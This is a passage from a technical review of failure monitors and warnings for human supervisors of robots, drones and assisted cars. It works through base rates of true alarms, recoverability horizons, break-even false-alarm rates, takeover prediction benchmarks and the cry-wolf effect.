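These results support adding a confidence level to a forecast, but only if that level falls when the forecast is likely to be wrong. The easiest measure to compute for the parcel forecast, the margin of sampling error, does not meet this condition because it does not reflect errors in the model. An operator who took a narrow margin as a sign of reliability could trust the forecast too much. Warmsley and colleagues cite earlier research showing that unreliable cues can make people's trust less accurate.

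A surprise index would be more useful here because it compares the model with real events. If the drones keep arriving later than predicted, the display could warn that the forecast no longer fits the mission. The index would still miss a danger that had not yet affected the drones, such as a storm ahead of them.

Explanations can also help operators recognize when a forecast is wrong. If an explanation attributed a forecast of a late finish to the long trips still to come, an operator who knew that another team had already collected some of those parcels could tell that the forecast was too pessimistic. But an explanation drawn from a faulty model can sound as convincing as one from a good model. Hurley and colleagues cite a 2023 review of research on explainable artificial intelligence in which people performed very poorly even when they reported more understanding and trust.

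Making people think before they accept advice may work better than giving them more to read. Hurley and colleagues also cite experiments in which this led participants to rely on advice more appropriately, although they disliked having to do it. In the parcel mission, the display could ask operators whether they expected to finish on time before it showed the forecast. Answering would take time and attention, and operators who had to do it at every update might well stop using the forecast.

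To test any of these additions, researchers could show some operators only the forecast and others the forecast with an explanation, and make some forecasts wrong in both groups. A useful explanation would lead operators to reject more of the wrong forecasts without rejecting more of the right ones. Forecasts with a plausible error, such as an unmodelled headwind, would make a better test than random numbers, because an attentive operator could spot those without an explanation.

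## When a warning is worth acting on

An operator who understands a warning still has to decide whether to act on it. The right decision depends on the monitor's accuracy, but also on how often missions fail, how much time is left and what the operator would give up by responding, so a monitor that predicts failures well can still be a poor aid.

### How many alarms are true

Suppose 2% of a robot's runs fail, and a monitor raises an alarm in 95% of the runs that would fail and 5% of those that would go well. Out of 1,000 runs, 20 fail and the monitor catches 19 of them. It also raises 49 false alarms among the 980 good runs, so only 19 of its 68 alarms, or about 28%, are true.

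In general, if p is the share of runs that fail, d the share of failures that the monitor catches and f its false-alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are true = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Catching the one remaining failure would barely help, because still only 20 of 69 alarms (29%) would be true. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 1.9% would help much more, because half the alarms would then be true.

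The same monitor's alarms are much more likely to be true where failure is common. If half of all runs failed, 95% of its alarms would be true. Failure was about this common in the parcel missions, where about half of the participants without a forecast missed the deadline. A real delivery service would presumably fail much less often, so a larger share of an equally good monitor's alarms would be false.

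### Whether a useful action remains

A true alarm helps only if the operator can still do something about the problem. For example, adding a drone ten seconds before the parcel deadline is probably pointless, because the last parcels are usually the farthest away.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured how long useful actions remain available to simulated robot arms. Neural networks controlled the arms, turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers saved the complete state of the robot and its controller every 8 or 10 steps, then tried different actions from each saved state.

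In some of these reruns, the controller continued. In others, the arm first followed a fixed recovery routine. It paused, sometimes lowered and released what it was holding, and pulled back before the controller resumed. Small random disturbances meant that the same starting point could lead to different outcomes. The researchers ran 128,340 continuations. They calculated the penalty for a third option, stopping and resetting the task, without simulating it.

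These reruns give each failed run a recoverability horizon, which is the latest saved state from which the best available action is still likely enough to succeed:

H = max { t : V(t) ≥ τ }

V(t) is the highest probability of succeeding in the time left, over all actions available at step t. The required probability τ was usually 50%. In one failed run, the horizon was step 48 of 220, so an alarm at step 56 would have been too late.

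One controller failed 66 times on tasks with added disturbances. Only 14 of these runs had a saved state from which continuing would succeed at least half the time. With the recovery routine also available, the number rose to 34, with a median horizon of step 64. In the other 32, neither action met this standard at any saved state, so even a very early alarm could not have rescued the run with these two actions.

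The recovery routine did not always help. A second controller had 25 recoverable runs out of 55 with either action, and deliberately weakened versions of the first controller did worse with the routine than without it. The horizon therefore depends on the response as well as the robot's situation. The chance of success also does not always fall steadily. In eight of the 20 failures that the researchers examined more closely, it dropped and then rose again with the recovery routine.

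### The break-even false-alarm rate

Now suppose that the only response to an alarm is to stop the robot, reset the task and try again. Count one reset as one unit of cost, and let each step of robot time cost c. A failed run ends in a reset anyway, so a true alarm saves only the time that the robot would have wasted. If failed runs last T_f steps and the alarm comes at step t_d, the saving is:

c(T_f − t_d)

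A false alarm interrupts a run that would have succeeded. It costs a reset and the expected cost C of completing the task from a fresh start, minus the time the robot no longer spends finishing the old run. If the alarm comes at step t_fa and the run would have finished at step T_s, the loss is:

1 + C − c(T_s − t_fa)

The monitor breaks even when the total savings equal the total losses. The break-even false-alarm rate is therefore:

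f* = [p / (1 − p)] × d × c(T_f − t_d) / [1 + C − c(T_s − t_fa)]

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues applied this formula to a monitor that raises an alarm when the arm has stopped making progress. They weighted time so that a typical successful run of 97 steps counts as much as a tenth of a reset. The table shows their figures for the first controller, converted to totals for 1,000 attempts.

| | True alarms | False alarms |
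|---|---|---|
| Number | 121, from 137 failures | 63, from 863 successes |
| Effect of each | Saves 87 steps, or 0.09 resets | Costs 1.24 resets |
| Total | Saves about 11 resets | Costs about 78 resets |

The savings from true alarms would offset fewer than nine false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 1.01%. The monitor's rate was 7.25%, although the researchers had set its threshold to give 5%. The main problem is that one false alarm cancels the savings from about 14 true ones. Base rates matter less, since about two in three of the monitor's alarms were true.

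Even for an ideal detector that recognised every failure at the first step, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate was only 2.8% to 3.3%, depending on when the false alarms came. For the second controller, the limit was 2.0% to 2.4%.

Standard measures of accuracy and timing do not show whether acting on a warning is worthwhile. The real monitors scored better on these measures in 61 of 75 comparisons, but stopping and resetting on their alarms did not clearly reduce cost, compared with never intervening, in any of 15 tests. Choosing alarm thresholds to minimise cost instead left five of eight setups with no alarms at all in the final test. A simple timer that stopped every run still going at step 168 almost broke even.

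These results depend on failures doing little harm. Every failure in the experiment was a robot running out of time, and none involved a broken object or an injured person. Suppose each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and a true alarm always prevented it. The break-even rate in the worked example would then rise from 1% to about 11%, and the monitor would be worth using. A monitor is also more likely to be worth using when failures are more frequent. With a weakened controller that failed in 34% of runs, one of the learned monitors reduced costs.

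Replacing the reset with the gentler recovery routine also cut the monitors' net losses by a factor of 3 to 13, but it still did not produce a clear gain with the two main controllers.

### What a human supervisor would change

No human operators took part in these tests, and the calculation assumes an immediate response to each alarm. If a supervisor took 40 steps to react, each true alarm would save 47 steps instead of 87, and the break-even rate would fall to about 0.5%. Remote pilots sometimes need 17 seconds to respond to guidance, which reduces the benefit of a warning in the same way.

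A supervisor can instead look at the robot before stopping it. Suppose that they always judge correctly, and that each look takes supervisor time worth 40 steps of robot time. A true alarm then saves 47 steps and a false one loses only 40, so the monitor is worth using as long as its false-alarm rate is below about 16%. But if each look took time worth more than 87 steps, perhaps because the supervisor had to leave more important work, even a monitor with no false alarms would be a net loss.

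Acting on a warning made more sense in the parcel missions, because failure was common and adding a drone was fairly cheap. Each additional success cost an estimated £500 or so with random predictions and about £130 with the real forecast. These figures come from separate experiments, but they suggest that accuracy can matter even when misleading warnings also improve the finish rate.

### Predicting when drivers take over

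Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested prediction under more natural conditions in *BATON*, a benchmark of recordings they collected from cars that can steer and control their own speed while the driver supervises. It contains 162 hours of driving by 150 people, some of it manual, and 1,793 takeovers in which the driver resumed control. In the main test, a model receives five seconds of data and predicts whether a takeover will happen within the next three.

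With the threshold set to allow one false alarm per hour, the best model caught 28% of takeovers. The benchmark averages about 11 takeovers per hour, so that setting would give roughly three true alarms for every false one but miss the other 72% of takeovers.

Even 28% overstates how well the model predicts takeovers, because it had data on the driver's use of the pedals and steering wheel and could recognise a takeover that had already begun. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a second test without these data, in which every recording of a takeover ended at least a second before the driver acted. The models then caught at most 2% of takeovers at one false alarm per hour, or at least four false alarms for every true one. Longer recordings did not help, so the available sensors probably miss the information that would reveal a driver's intention.

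Little time separates the driver's action from the change of control in a takeover. Wang and Zhou's *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) covers 6,206 takeovers during ordinary lane keeping or car following. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the assistance switched off in 65.6% of cases, but the median lead was only 0.08 seconds.

The danger did not end when the driver took over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at that moment. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before it. The conflict took a median of about 2.1 seconds to ease. A warning therefore has to leave time for the driver to react and for the response to take effect.

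Wang and Zhou also found that drivers were more likely to take over when the car approached the vehicle ahead more aggressively than a model of human braking would have. Adding this measure to a takeover predictor raised its AUROC only slightly, from 0.756 to 0.765. The AUROC is the probability that the predictor gives a higher score to a random moment just before a takeover than to a random moment without one. It does not depend on how common takeovers are, so it cannot show how many alarms would be false. Wang and Zhou note that calculating false alarms per hour would require continuous driving data instead of their selected episodes.

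These driving models learn patterns from recordings to predict what a person will do. They are not examples of formal verification, because they have no specification to check and do not predict whether a system will meet a requirement. The comparison is still useful because base rates, lead time and the consequences of acting or not acting matter for any alarm, whatever method produces it.

A formal forecast can also raise many false alarms, even if its model is perfect. With its 99% standard, the parcel display would warn about every mission with an 80% chance of success, and four out of five of those missions would finish on time anyway.

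A reliable probability lets designers choose a sensible threshold for acting on a warning. Suppose an extra drone costs £200 and would certainly save a mission that would otherwise fail. If success is worth £1,000, adding the drone pays off on average when the chance of failure is above 20%. Acting at a 1% chance of failure makes sense only if success is worth more than £20,000.

### Looking further ahead

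To warn earlier, a monitor usually has to predict further ahead, and more can change in that time. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* notes that a very early alert is more likely to become a false alarm because the threat may disappear.

Tsai and Hariri tested this trade-off with the mission monitor for simulated cars described earlier. Before the car carries out a command, the monitor predicts the next few steps and rejects the command if the car would become unsafe or unable to complete its mission. The table shows how the results changed with the number of steps predicted. A false rejection is the rejection of a command that would have been fine. The researchers counted these in separate missions without faults.

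| Steps predicted | Missions completed despite faults | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1% |
| 2 | 54% | 2% |
| 4 | 72% | 8% |
| 6 | 73% | 11% |
| 8 | 73% | 2% |

The monitor makes more false rejections as it looks further ahead, up to six steps. At eight steps the rate drops to 2%, which Tsai and Hariri do not explain. The drop may be chance, since the success rates in the fault-free missions were all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that there were only six missions for each setting. The gain from looking four steps ahead instead of one or two is more convincing, and looking further than four added almost nothing.

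In all 30 missions that failed despite the monitor, the car had switched to its fallback behaviour, which slowed it down and kept it in its lane. Better prediction would not have helped much in the cases where the monitor had already detected the problem in time.

### Robots that learn when to ask for help

A robot can learn to predict whether a person's help would make a difference, rather than only whether it will fail. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a program to do this for a robot that explores unfamiliar places. The training data came from 134 simulated missions, and a model of human supervisors generated some of the interventions.

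The program learned to estimate how much progress the robot would make alone and how much after an intervention. Training rewarded requests that led to useful help and penalised requests made when the robot could make progress alone. To check the value of help, the researchers replayed 40 simulated situations with and without an intervention. The robot explored on average 7.7 square metres more with help.

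Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged Spot robot outdoors in three ten-minute sessions. They placed waypoints on a map when the robot needed help, and also had to check its object labels. One session had no alerts. In another, fixed rules triggered an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In the third, the learned program triggered the alerts.

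| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Number of alerts | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | None | 47% | 63% |
| Time to recover after an alert | None | 14 s | 11 s |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With learned requests, the robot explored significantly more than in either of the other sessions, and participants reported significantly less workload. Trust and recovery time did not differ significantly. Participants said alerts were most useful when they were busy checking objects, because they no longer had to watch the robot constantly. An alert can therefore reduce workload even though it interrupts the operator.

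The higher success rate of the learned requests is harder to interpret. An alert counted as successful if the robot made progress after an intervention and before the next alert. Fewer alerts leave more time between them for progress that might have happened without the intervention. The area explored does not have this problem and is better evidence of a benefit.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users responded immediately, while real operators may delay or ignore a request. Most of the participants were novices. The program offers no formal guarantee that it will ask for help when the robot needs it.

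### Operators who stop responding

The calculations so far assume that the operator responds to each alarm on its merits, but too many false alarms can change how people respond to all alarms. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, which summarises older research, explains that designers usually set alarm thresholds low to avoid missing a critical event. People then get many false alarms, lose trust, and respond more slowly or not at all.

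*Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) collects older figures on alarm overload and false alarms. Computer security teams reported an average of 4,484 alerts a day in 2023, could not deal with 67% of them, and considered 83% false. In hospitals, between 85% and 99.4% of alarms were invalid.

The cry-wolf effect is not always a mistake. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports laboratory experiments in which students ran a simulated chemical plant while doing arithmetic. In every group, the alarm caught 80% of faults and had a false-alarm rate of 40%. Faults occurred more often in some groups than in others, so the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%.

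Among the 35 people for whom half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms. They could not check an alarm, and a wrong decision lost them as many points as a correct one earned. Ignoring every alarm was therefore the best strategy when most were false. It would be a terrible strategy in a real plant where a missed fault could cause an explosion.

In a second experiment, 80 other students could check each alarm against the plant's data, which took about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, people checked nearly all of them. But checking took time away from the arithmetic. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, people completed about 61 tasks, compared with about 75 in the first experiment. Making each check take 14 seconds did not bring the effect back, although Manzey and colleagues found in another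 experiment that extra work from other tasks affected how people responded.

In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) played warning beeps to drivers watching short dashcam videos. When every video contained a hazard, the beeps helped drivers respond faster, and earlier beeps helped more. In a second experiment, half of the videos contained no hazard and some beeps were false alarms. The beeps then did not help drivers detect real hazards, whether 50% or 80% of the beeps were correct.

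False alarms may not be the only reason, because hazards were also less common in the second experiment. Participants found over 90% of the hazards anyway, which left little room for improvement. They were also watching closely, and a distracted driver might gain more from a beep.

For operators of autonomous systems, being able to check an alarm may matter as much as the false-alarm rate. An operator may be able to confirm in a few seconds that a rule was broken if the monitor shows the events behind the alarm, but can't check the parcel forecast that quickly.
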